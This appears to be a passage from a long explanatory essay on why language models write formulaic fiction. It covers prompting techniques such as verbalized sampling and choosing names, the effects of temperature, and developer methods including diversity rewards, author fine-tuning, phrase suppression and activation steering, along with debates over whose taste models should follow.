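A writer can benefit most from settling the choices that shape the whole scene, such as how it ends, what a character hides and what stays unexplained. In the six-stage experiment by Li, Hu and colleagues, stories stayed more varied when a person wrote the plan and models did everything else. Putting these choices in one message probably also helps, since the models that Laban and Hayashi tested did much worse when the same information was split across several messages, though their tasks weren't fiction.

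Bans that a writer adds during the session, such as "no reconciliation, no clichés", often fail, and a vague one may have no effect. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) draws on 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages and compares several ways to stop models from reusing the same names. An instruction to avoid clichéd names didn't help. Repetition rose slightly, though by no more than chance could explain.

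Giving each model a list of its 20 most common names to avoid reduced repetition, but the models began to repeat other names. One Gemma model used "Hemlock" 44 times. A Llama model that had rarely named its characters began to do so, and called 78 of them "Zorvath". In the English stories, the share of characters whose first name appears in US name records fell from 52% to 20%. A writer working on one story can avoid these problems by choosing the names herself.

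The same approach works for the plot. Here is a revised prompt, also invented, that says what should happen:

> Halina, a locksmith, hasn't seen her sister Ruth for ten years. Ruth comes into the shop to have a key cut. Halina sold the shop last week and doesn't tell her. The buyer's tape measure is lying on the counter, and neither of them mentions it. Ruth wants to know whether their mother asked for her at the end, but she talks only about the key. Halina charges her the full price. Ruth pays and leaves, and Halina serves the next customer. Narrate only what someone standing in the shop could see and hear.

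The last sentence replaces three bans, because a bystander can't feel Halina's chest tighten, follow her realisations or draw a lesson from them. No experiment has compared such a rule with the bans it replaces, but the rule fits the experience of the novelist with the style guide. Hobbyists who write with models also report that specific facts work better than labels. "Halina is proud" invites a stereotype, whereas telling the model that she charges her own sister full price shows it what kind of pride the writer means.

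### Asking for several options with probabilities

The revised prompt doesn't say who the next customer is. The writer may be happy to leave that to the model, but without getting the same customer every time. *Verbalized Sampling* takes its title from a technique for this, which works as follows:

1. The writer asks for several versions in a single reply, usually five, and tells the model to give a probability with each.
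2. She can also ask for unusual versions, for example by requiring every probability to be below 0.10.
3. The model writes the versions and puts a number beside each.
4. The writer picks the one she likes, or draws one at random.

The model generates the numbers as part of its text rather than reading them from its internal probabilities. Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit to the fact that the most likely reply to a request for one story is a typical story, while the most likely reply to a request for a range of stories with probabilities is a varied set. Their mathematical argument that this could restore the base model's variety assumes that the stated probabilities are accurate, but they don't need to be accurate for a writer who simply picks her favourite story.

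In one example, the story must begin "Without a goodbye,". Three ordinary requests all produced stories about a woman called Elara who has vanished and left one side of the bed cold. Verbalized sampling produced one story about a friend who announces by email that he is moving to Patagonia, one about the last star in the universe going out, and one about a DJ who collapses behind his turntables.

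For the main test on stories, the team gave nine models 100 story openings and collected 30 continuations of each opening with every method. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all from 2025 or earlier. The diversity score is

$$100\times(1-\bar s)$$

where $\bar s$ is the average similarity in meaning between two continuations of the same opening, according to an automatic measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored their quality. Averaging the published results over the nine models gives:

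| Request | Diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| One story at a time | 22.3 | 59.7 |
| One story, then "another" in the same conversation | 26.0 | 60.3 |
| Five stories in a list | 29.6 | 56.9 |
| Five stories with probabilities | 34.7 | 56.5 |
| Five with probabilities, then five more in the same conversation | 36.0 | 59.0 |
| Step-by-step thinking, then five with probabilities | 38.2 | 57.4 |

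Verbalized sampling in its basic form raised diversity by 56% and lowered quality by about three points. GPT-4.1-mini lost almost seven points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 lost none. Asking for further batches in the same conversation restored most of the lost quality. Zhang and colleagues report that larger models benefit more, but with the basic method on stories, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained slightly less diversity than their smaller versions.

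The automatic score is an imperfect measure of plot variety because it can count two reconciliations in different settings as quite different stories. In a smaller test, people rated the plots of paired stories by DeepSeek R1 from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), with 30 pairs per method. The average was 2.74 for ordinary requests, 2.76 for lists and 3.06 for verbalized sampling. This suggests that verbalized sampling gives a real but modest gain in plot variety.

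It isn't clear how much the probabilities add. By the automatic score, a plain list achieves nearly 60% of the gain, but the people who rated plots saw almost no benefit from the list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all possible answers in one list, or worse. For example, when GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, the list covered 92.8% of the possible answers and verbalized sampling covered 87.2%. Those questions didn't ask for stories, and adding "with probabilities" to a request is easy, so it still seems worth trying.

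For single details, the best evidence comes from names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had models write a story with placeholders instead of names and then propose five sets of names with probabilities. The software drew one set and filled in the placeholders. To measure repetition, the team calculated the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name. If name $i$ belongs to $c_i$ of the $N$ characters, this is

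$$\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

If three of ten characters are named Elara and no other name repeats, the chance that two characters picked at random share a name is 6/90, or about 6.7%. The average for ordinary stories was similar, at 7.3%. Placeholders and name sets reduced this chance by 89% on average, and a running tally that penalised names already in use brought the reduction to 95%.

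Placeholders alone worked much less well, and Elara remained the most common name in 8 of 19 models. The full method used about 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary request. Its benefit appears only over many stories, and the results don't show that plots became more varied. Asking for five possible next customers in Halina's shop applies the same idea to another small detail, but nobody has tested that.

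### Why a higher temperature rarely changes the plot

Some software lets the writer set the temperature, although most chat apps hide it. If a word has probability $p_i$ at the standard setting of 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

In the earlier example, the model gave "Amara" a probability of 0.30 and "Piotr" 0.02, which makes "Amara" 15 times as likely. At a temperature of 2, "Amara" is only about 3.9 times as likely, and at 0.5, 225 times as likely. If the temperature is high enough, the model produces nonsense, because thousands of unsuitable words each get a small chance.

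Temperature acts on one word at a time, whereas a plot depends on many words. Suppose the model is about to write the sister's apology. A higher temperature might turn "I should have called" into "I ought to have rung". Forgiveness is the likely next step after either sentence, so the scene stays the same. The plot changes only if an unusual word happens to change what follows, for instance if the sister says "I should have sued".

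Experiments with fiction mostly support this. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) gave one model the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures from almost 0 to 2, and the stories were not more diverse at higher temperatures. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* varied the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 for several models. Only a model trained on example answers changed appreciably. Its self-similarity score fell from 99.2 to 76.9, but even at a temperature of 1.0, its stories were rarely closer to a human story than to one another.

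The most specific result comes from *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026). Raising the temperature of a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to write more varied stories slightly increased the variety of names, style and tone but left the variety of genres largely unchanged. The ordinary version's stories were less varied at a temperature of 1.2 than the trained version's were at 0.8. Genre is a rough stand-in for plot, and none of these tests measured how much endings varied. Still, if a writer wants the sisters to part as strangers, the revised prompt will probably help more than the temperature setting.

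### Changing the text the model reads

Once drafting starts, the story so far influences what the model writes next, so the writer can guide it through the text she provides. She might paste in a page of her own prose and ask for the scene in the same style. The model may match the page's vocabulary and sentence length more reliably than its tension, since post-training made OLMo less responsive to the kind of fiction it was continuing. Hobbyists report that if they edit an early scene to show another side of a character, that side often appears in later scenes.

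Working in short passages gives the writer more chances to decide what happens. If the model writes the whole scene at once, it settles Ruth's first words, the small talk and the goodbye before the writer can respond. If it stops after Ruth asks for the key, the writer can choose Halina's answer. The Aarhus experiments didn't vary the length of the turns, so this advice is untested.

Suppose the model's draft follows the prompt until Ruth takes out her purse, and then Halina waves the money away. Objecting would leave the gesture in the context. If the writer instead replaces the line with "Four pounds eighty", the model continues from a colder Halina. Laban and Hayashi's results with fresh conversations support this, though again not for fiction. When a chat app doesn't let them edit the model's replies, some writers paste the corrected scene into a new conversation and continue there.

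Software with a shared editor makes such changes easier, because the person and the model work on the same document and discuss it in a chat window alongside. *Beyond chat*, a 2025 conference paper by Ocampo, Bown and Grace, reports two user studies of this design. In the first, 23 visitors to a Sydney museum wrote a short science-fiction story with GPT-3.5 in June 2023. Eleven were randomly assigned both the editor and the chat window, and the other 12 had only the chat.

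People with the editor were more likely to say that the story contained their own words, and they felt more immersed in the writing. Those with only the chat agreed more strongly that the AI had done most of the work. None of these differences was statistically significant, which isn't surprising with so few people, but the written comments fit the same pattern. Chat users mostly described themselves as supplying ideas and instructions, and one compared it to giving someone a cake recipe "and letting it do it". Editor users more often wrote something themselves and asked the model to improve or expand it.

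In the second study, in August 2024, 25 people used an improved editor with GPT-4o, which could change single words instead of replacing the whole text. Twenty described the experience as highly enjoyable, and many thought the editor gave them more control than ordinary chatbots. But this study had no chat-only group, so they were comparing the editor with their memories of other tools. Two people who said the AI had done most of the work saw no benefit in the editor.

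Both studies measured how people felt about their contribution, and neither compared the stories. Nobody knows whether stories from the shared editor have fewer tidy endings or stated themes than those from the chat. Feeling in control may also be a poor guide to how much the model shaped a story, since most people in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment didn't notice that their assistant was slanted. Several users of the improved editor couldn't tell which changes the model had made. In the earlier study, one person who had asked for more advanced language said that "the style of the writing no longer feels like mine". Writers who use such an editor would benefit from comparing versions after each change.

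### Checking structure, then wording

After drafting, it makes sense to check the structure before removing unwanted phrases, because a new event can make polished sentences useless. Polishing also does little for structure, as StoryScope's editing test showed. A writer who only polished Halina's scene would miss the problem with the free key, because "She pushed the coins back across the counter" is a good plain sentence, even though it reconciles the sisters. The writer can check that the scene keeps each choice she settled at the start: the sale is still a secret, Ruth hasn't asked her question, and Halina has charged the full price.

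One good draft may have been luck, so a writer who plans to reuse the revised prompt can run the 20-story test on both versions and count the scenes in which the sisters make up, including any accepted apology or refused payment. In an invented example, the count is 16 out of 20 for the open prompt and 3 out of 20 for the revised one. The Wilson intervals run from 58% to 92% and from 5% to 36%, so the improvement is very unlikely to be chance. If the writer wanted no reconciliations at all, the revised prompt has closed 81% of the gap between the open prompt's result and that goal.

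To find out which sentence of the prompt made the difference, she could remove the rule about what a bystander can see and hear, run the prompt another 20 times, and count again.

The same 20 scenes may also reveal new defaults. In 12 of them, for example, the next customer might be a small boy with a broken bicycle lock, and Halina might smile at him. The prompt didn't specify the customer, and a kind moment with a child could bring back some of the comfort the writer removed from the rest of the scene. The writer can then choose the customer herself, or ask the model for five options with probabilities and use the least consoling one.

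## What can developers change, and whose taste should the model follow?

Unlike a writer in a chat window, a developer can change the rewards and examples used in training, the way the software picks each word, and the numbers inside the model while it writes. Researchers have tested at least four such methods on fiction. Each weakens some of a model's defaults but replaces them with something else, such as the preferences of web forum voters or the voice of one novelist. Choosing a method therefore also means choosing whose taste the model should follow.

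### Rewarding good stories that are unusual

Ordinary training on comparisons rewards the better of two stories, however many similar ones the model already writes. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, gave extra weight to good stories that differ from the other stories for the same prompt. They call this difference deviation. A program measures how far apart two stories are in meaning or in style. If there are $n$ stories for a prompt and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between stories $i$ and $j$, a simple version of deviation is the average distance to the others:

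$$\delta_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}d_{ij}$$

Suppose a prompt about a locksmith has four good stories. Three end in a reconciliation, and in the fourth the locksmith burns down the shop. Suppose also that the reconciliations are 0.2 apart and each is 0.6 from the fire. Each reconciliation then has a deviation, or average distance from the other three stories, of about 0.33, and the fire has a deviation of 0.6. If each story is weighted by its deviation, the reconciliations together still outweigh the fire, but by 1.0 to 0.6 instead of 3 to 1.

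The training stories came from a Reddit forum where people answer writing prompts, with readers' upvotes as the measure of quality. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*, the models' stories became 23% more diverse, while their quality score fell by 5%. The best model had only eight billion parameters, yet its stories were about as varied as the human ones and similar in quality to those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Given the prompt "Why are you shaking, my love? You're king now," GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous new rulers, while the retrained model's stories ranged from bear princes to supernatural tales set under water.

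These are different premises, so the method changes more than wording, but it may not change the shape of the story as much. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* looks at two features that similarity scores can miss, the type of opening and the emotional arc (how the mood rises and falls). For example, stories about a bear prince and a drowned queen can both move from fear to acceptance, and a program that compares them may still count them as very different. Both features became less varied even when developers used training methods meant to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the reward.

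The effect of training a model for diversity also depends on how developers define diversity. In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), the number of different words in a model's answers rose by 35.1% when training favoured answers to which the model assigned low probability, but by 2% when another model judged which answers were diverse. Neither figure measures how much the plots varied.

A developer who rewards only difference will get nonsense, because incoherent text differs from everything else. One solution is to multiply a story's quality score by its diversity score. *Creative Priming* (2026) compares its own method with this one. In an invented example, an incoherent story with 0.1 for quality and 0.9 for diversity gets 0.09. A polished story about a reconciliation, with 0.8 and 0.2, gets 0.16, and a fairly good story about a parting, with 0.7 and 0.6, gets 0.42. The formula can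 include a third factor for distance from a fixed set of answers, which would let a developer push a model away from its known defaults.

Rewards also work only on stories the model already writes at least occasionally, so *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* starts with more pretraining on varied creative writing and applies the reward afterwards.

All these methods need a judge of quality, and the model learns that judge's taste. Chung and colleagues' models learned from stories that Reddit users liked. If those users rarely upvoted quiet stories without a twist, the training would make such stories rarer, even if the models' other stories became more diverse.

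### Training on one author's books

A developer can train a model to write like a particular person instead of widening its range. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared this approach with the work of 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. The writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Each writer and model received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed description of the passage's content.

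For 30 living authors, the team then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each, and trained the copy to write the passage from the description. Readers compared a human and a machine passage without knowing which was which. These are the shares of comparisons in which they chose the machine's:

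| Readers | Question | Instructions and samples only | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 28 trained writers | Closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| The 28 trained writers | Better written? | 27% | 58% |
| 516 college-educated readers | Closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |
| 516 college-educated readers | Better written? | 57% | 70% |

The first column of percentages follows from the study's odds ratios, which can sound more dramatic. The ratio for style among trained writers after fine-tuning was 8.16, but it divides the odds of choosing the machine passage by the odds of choosing the human one. For a share $p$, that is the ordinary odds squared:

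$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

With $p=0.74$, this gives about 8.1, but the trained writers chose the machine passage roughly three times as often as the human one.

Fine-tuning clearly changed the wording. An automatic detector classified 97% of the machine passages as machine-written before fine-tuning, but only 3% afterwards. Clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between a high detector score and the trained writers' dislike of a passage before fine-tuning, and almost none of it afterwards.

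The experiment doesn't show a change in plot or character, because the prompt supplied both. The prompt usually also specified first- or third-person narration. A model trained on a novelist who writes bleak endings might write more of them, but testing that would require a prompt that leaves the ending open. The comparison also used only 30 fine-tuned passages, one per author, and the human competitors were imitating those authors.

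Training a model on one author and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost $25 to $276 (median $81), not counting the human work of turning that text into a novel. Models trained on authors with more published text didn't produce better imitations, at least within the range the team tested. These results are encouraging for a writer who wants help in her own voice, but the study used the complete works of established authors, and a beginner may have only a few stories.

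A more serious problem is that fine-tuning can make a model reproduce passages from books in its pretraining data. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, as a commercial writing assistant might. The models then reproduced parts of copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data, sometimes more than 460 consecutive words. Training on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led to the reproduction of text by more than 30 other authors.

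Liu and colleagues report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. That figure counts every run of at least five matching words across 100 attempts per passage. In the tests across authors, runs of five to nine words made up about 77% of the matched text, and runs of 50 or more made up 5.6%. The short runs inflate the overall figure, but chance alone doesn't explain them, because comparisons with unrelated books gave far lower figures. For *Coraline*, the most extreme case, long runs alone covered 69% of the book.

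Fine-tuning only on public-domain books doesn't prevent a model from reproducing copyrighted text. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels led to about as much copying of another author's copyrighted text as fine-tuning on Murakami did, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories led to little. This suggests that the text was already in the model and that fine-tuning on real books made it accessible again. Chakrabarty and colleagues found no copying in their own passages, but they compared each passage only with the work of the author it imitated, so they could have missed sentences copied from other authors.

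### Suppressing overused phrases

A much narrower method targets phrases such as "voice barely above a whisper". *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) first finds the phrases a model overuses by collecting 2,000 of its stories and dividing each phrase's frequency in them by its frequency in human writing. For Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, the ratio for "Elara" was 85,513. This is so high partly because people hardly ever use the name. The ratio for "heart", "hammered" and "ribs" in sequence, ignoring small words such as "against", was 1,192.

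Their software then watches the model write. When a banned phrase appears, the software goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. With a ban strength $s$ between 0 and 1, the new probability is

$$p_{\text{new}}=p_{\text{old}}\times10^{-10s}$$

Paech and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for an essay on tapestry weaving when "tapestry" is on the list of banned phrases. The word has a probability of 0.99, and the next candidate, "mural", has 0.0005. At a strength of 0.2, the probability of "tapestry" falls to 0.0099. That is still about 20 times the probability of "mural", which the software excludes as too unlikely, so the essay keeps its subject. At a strength of 0.4, the software removed about 90% of the banned phrases from ordinary stories but, unlike an outright ban, allowed them when the prompt asked for them.

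Going back and redrawing slowed text generation by 69% with 1,000 banned phrases and by 96% with 8,000. The team therefore also developed a way to train the suppression into the model. For example, when a story is about to introduce "Princess Elara", the model learns to prefer several other names, such as Nadia, Freya and Isolde. This removed 83% to 92% of the banned phrases from Gemma's stories and changed quality scores by no more than about one point out of 100. Standard training on comparisons removed slightly fewer phrases and lowered Gemma's quality scores by 5 to 13 points. All these scores came from other models, so they don't show what human readers would think.

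This method doesn't change the plot. If developers ban descriptions of hearts hammering against ribs, the character is still frightened for the same reason, and the model may just give her shaking hands instead. Gemma's overall vocabulary was no more varied after training, at 95% to 101% of its earlier level, so the model had apparently swapped its favourite phrases for others.

The new phrases could become the next defaults, as "Hemlock" and "Zorvath" did when Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned common names. Spreading the probability over several names should reduce the risk, but a developer would need to count the names again after each round. The same could happen after OpenAI's removal of goblins from its training data, which took away one kind of metaphor without settling what should replace it. Paech and colleagues also warn that an automatic list could suppress a dialect or a minority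 style, and recommend that a person check it.

### Adding a direction to the model's internal state

Activation steering changes a model while it writes, without retraining it or altering the prompt. At each of its layers, or stages of processing, a model represents a token as a long list of numbers. Researchers collect pairs of passages that differ in one quality, calculate the average difference between their lists, and use the result as a direction. Adding that direction at every step pushes the text towards the quality. In the version by Vechtomova, French and colleagues, in *Activation Steering for Creative Estrangement*, the numbers $h_t$ at step $t$ become

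$$h_t+\alpha\,s(t)\,d$$

where $d$ is the direction, $\alpha$ is the strength, and $s(t)$ falls from 1 at the first token to 0 at the 200th. Without this gradual fall, the text breaks down into repetition.

The team wanted Llama 3.1 8B to make ordinary things strange, as the films of Andrei Tarkovsky and David Lynch do. They used 60 pairs of passages, each with a plain and a strange version of the same scene. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the resulting stories from 1 to 5. At strengths from 2 to 6, the score for literary prose rose from about 1.8 to 3.3, but strangeness hardly increased. Between 7.5 and 8, strangeness jumped from 2.5 to 3.5, while coherence fell from 3.8 to about 2.7. No strength gave both high strangeness and high coherence.

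Combining two directions worked better. The team built the second from pairs of literary passages in which only one contained an impossible event, such as a dead person's letter that changes its contents, and added the two directions at neighbouring layers. Strangeness then generally scored between 2.0 and 3.3, and coherence mostly stayed above the level of the collapse. In one of these stories, Emily stands at the edge of a cliff, staring at it, and the narrator adds, "They said the cliff was not there."

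A prompt asking for experimental prose made the stories strange in a different way, through lowercase sentences and trailing dots. Six people read 16 stories without knowing which method had produced each one, and rated the steered stories 3.75 for strangeness and the prompted ones 3.46. In direct comparisons, they picked the steered story as stranger 16 times out of 24. Chance alone would produce a result at least that favourable about 8% of the time, even if all the judgments were independent. The comments are more informative than the ratings, because readers mentioned events and contradictions in the steered stories but formatting in the prompted ones.

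Steering therefore changed the facts of a story as well as its style, but it left much of the basic plot in place. In the printed examples, the woman still returns to her childhood home or waits for a bus. She is called Emily in every steered version of the childhood story. The team used the same random seed each time, which makes a repeated name more likely, but the default name remained even when the steering was strong enough to remove the cliff from the story.

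The method requires access to the model's internal numbers, and developers have to choose the layers and strengths separately for each model. Mistral 7B lost coherence at lower strengths than Llama. The direction also reflects the taste of whoever writes the passages. Vechtomova and colleagues wrote theirs with Claude Opus 4.6, so some of Claude's preferences may have replaced those of the models they tested.

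### Which readers should training please?

Training on reader preferences doesn't avoid the question of taste, because different groups of readers prefer different prose. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, before the model was fine-tuned, trained writers usually judged the human passage better written, while other readers more often chose the machine's. Rewarding the other readers' choices would teach a model to write prose that trained writers usually reject.

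The two groups also valued different things. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed the reasons readers gave for their choices in this experiment. General readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow. Trained writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives and how particular images or sentences served the whole. The general readers also agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance, so their average preference describes few individual readers.

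Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and machine passages, and 54% preferred the machine's. A reward signal that always followed that majority would not reflect the preferences of the other 46%.

Expert taste isn't a stable target either. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the trained writers after telling them that they had preferred some machine passages. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good machine writing from human writing, and some began to doubt their professional judgment. Several redefined the point of writing, giving less importance to the quality of the text and more to the process and intention behind it. These reactions to unwelcome news may not last, but they shift attention from which text is better to who made the choices in it.

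### Serving the writer's intention

One view is that a model should shape a story only as the writer wants. OpenAI took roughly this position in the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. It asked its models to support a creator's vision even where their own aesthetic preferences might differ. Anthropic asks Claude, in the constitution it published in January 2026, to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Its example is a user who wants an essay to flow better and probably doesn't want its content changed.

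Some research on writers supports this view. Guo and colleagues, as summarised by Chakrabarty and Dhillon, found that writers decide deliberately when and how to use AI, based on values such as authenticity and craftsmanship. A model that adds a reconciliation without telling the writer overrides such a decision.

But writers often have no intention for the model to follow. Someone who types an eight-word request for a locksmith story hasn't decided how it ends, so the model must use some default. OpenAI's document recognised this and set a default for open requests, asking for originality and warning against happy-ever-after endings and neat lessons. This default is itself a taste, even if many writers share it, and it has only partly determined what the models write. In StoryScope, GPT-5.4 left more reconciliations partial or ambiguous than other models did, which fits this default, but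 machine stories in general still stated their themes more often than human ones.

A writer's intention can also conflict with another author's interests. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that developers should prevent models from imitating individual authors except in parody, and that training a model on an author's books to emulate that author should not count as fair use under American copyright law. Copyright doesn't protect style itself, so the second proposal is about how courts should treat copying books for training. If courts accepted it, a writer who wanted the locksmith story in Margaret Atwood's voice might not get it.

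### A partner that resists

Other people want a model that doesn't simply do what they ask. Vechtomova and colleagues report that novelists in an early study (Calderwood et al., 2020) used language models as constraints that pushed the boundaries of their writing. Vechtomova and colleagues want something similar from their steered stories, which they compare to the stained walls where Leonardo da Vinci advised young artists to find their own subjects.

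This is a good argument for surprise, but a weaker one for giving a model a taste of its own. A stained wall has no taste, and it helps because it leaves so much open. A model's defaults usually leave less open, because they settle the ending and state the theme. The models in the Aarhus co-writing experiments also mostly built on what people wrote, so they offered little resistance.

A human editor who objects to an ending can give reasons specific to that story. When a model supplies a reconciliation, it may have supplied the same one to thousands of other users, and the writer may not recognise this as a habit and so have no chance to argue with it.

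A writer who wants resistance can also ask for it, for example by requesting three objections to her ending, and the model is then still serving her intention. But she can only ask for kinds of resistance she has thought of, and a good editor raises objections that haven't occurred to her. Hwang and colleagues, in another study that Chakrabarty and Dhillon summarise, found that writers welcomed personalised tools but wanted them to support their growth as writers and not just produce text. A model that perfectly matched writers' existing habits would do little to help them grow.

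The right amount of resistance may also depend on the stage of the work. According to the same summary, Gero and colleagues relate the kinds of help writers want to the processes of writing. Writers probably welcome an unexpected idea more during planning than when they have asked the model to fix one awkward sentence.

### The same defaults for millions of people

A default that helps each writer can still make fiction as a whole less varied, as Doshi and Hauser found with story ideas. People concerned about this judge a model by all the stories it helps produce. Chung and colleagues changed their training for this reason, and the narrowing that Li and colleagues measured in OLMo adds to the concern.

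The experiments so far cover small sets of stories under controlled conditions. They don't show that the fiction people publish or read has become narrower. Many people want a familiar plot. The heaviest users in Gupta and colleagues' study asked for version after version of nearly the same story, and a developer who trained the model to keep changing the plot might spoil the stories for them.

There is no single human standard for the right amount of variety, either. Matching the conflict-heavy fiction of the *New Yorker*, for example, would make a model's stories more dramatic than many users want. Fine-tuning on individual authors could in principle give each user a different voice, but if most users chose the same few bestselling novelists, their stories would again be alike, though in a different way.

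A developer can partly avoid the conflict between individual and collective interests by changing a default only where the user has left the choice open. Paech and colleagues' weaker ban does this for phrases, but nobody has shown that it works for endings or motives. It would also fail some users who leave a choice open because they expect the usual one. For example, a parent who asks for a bedtime story about a locksmith may not mention the ending because she expects a happy one.
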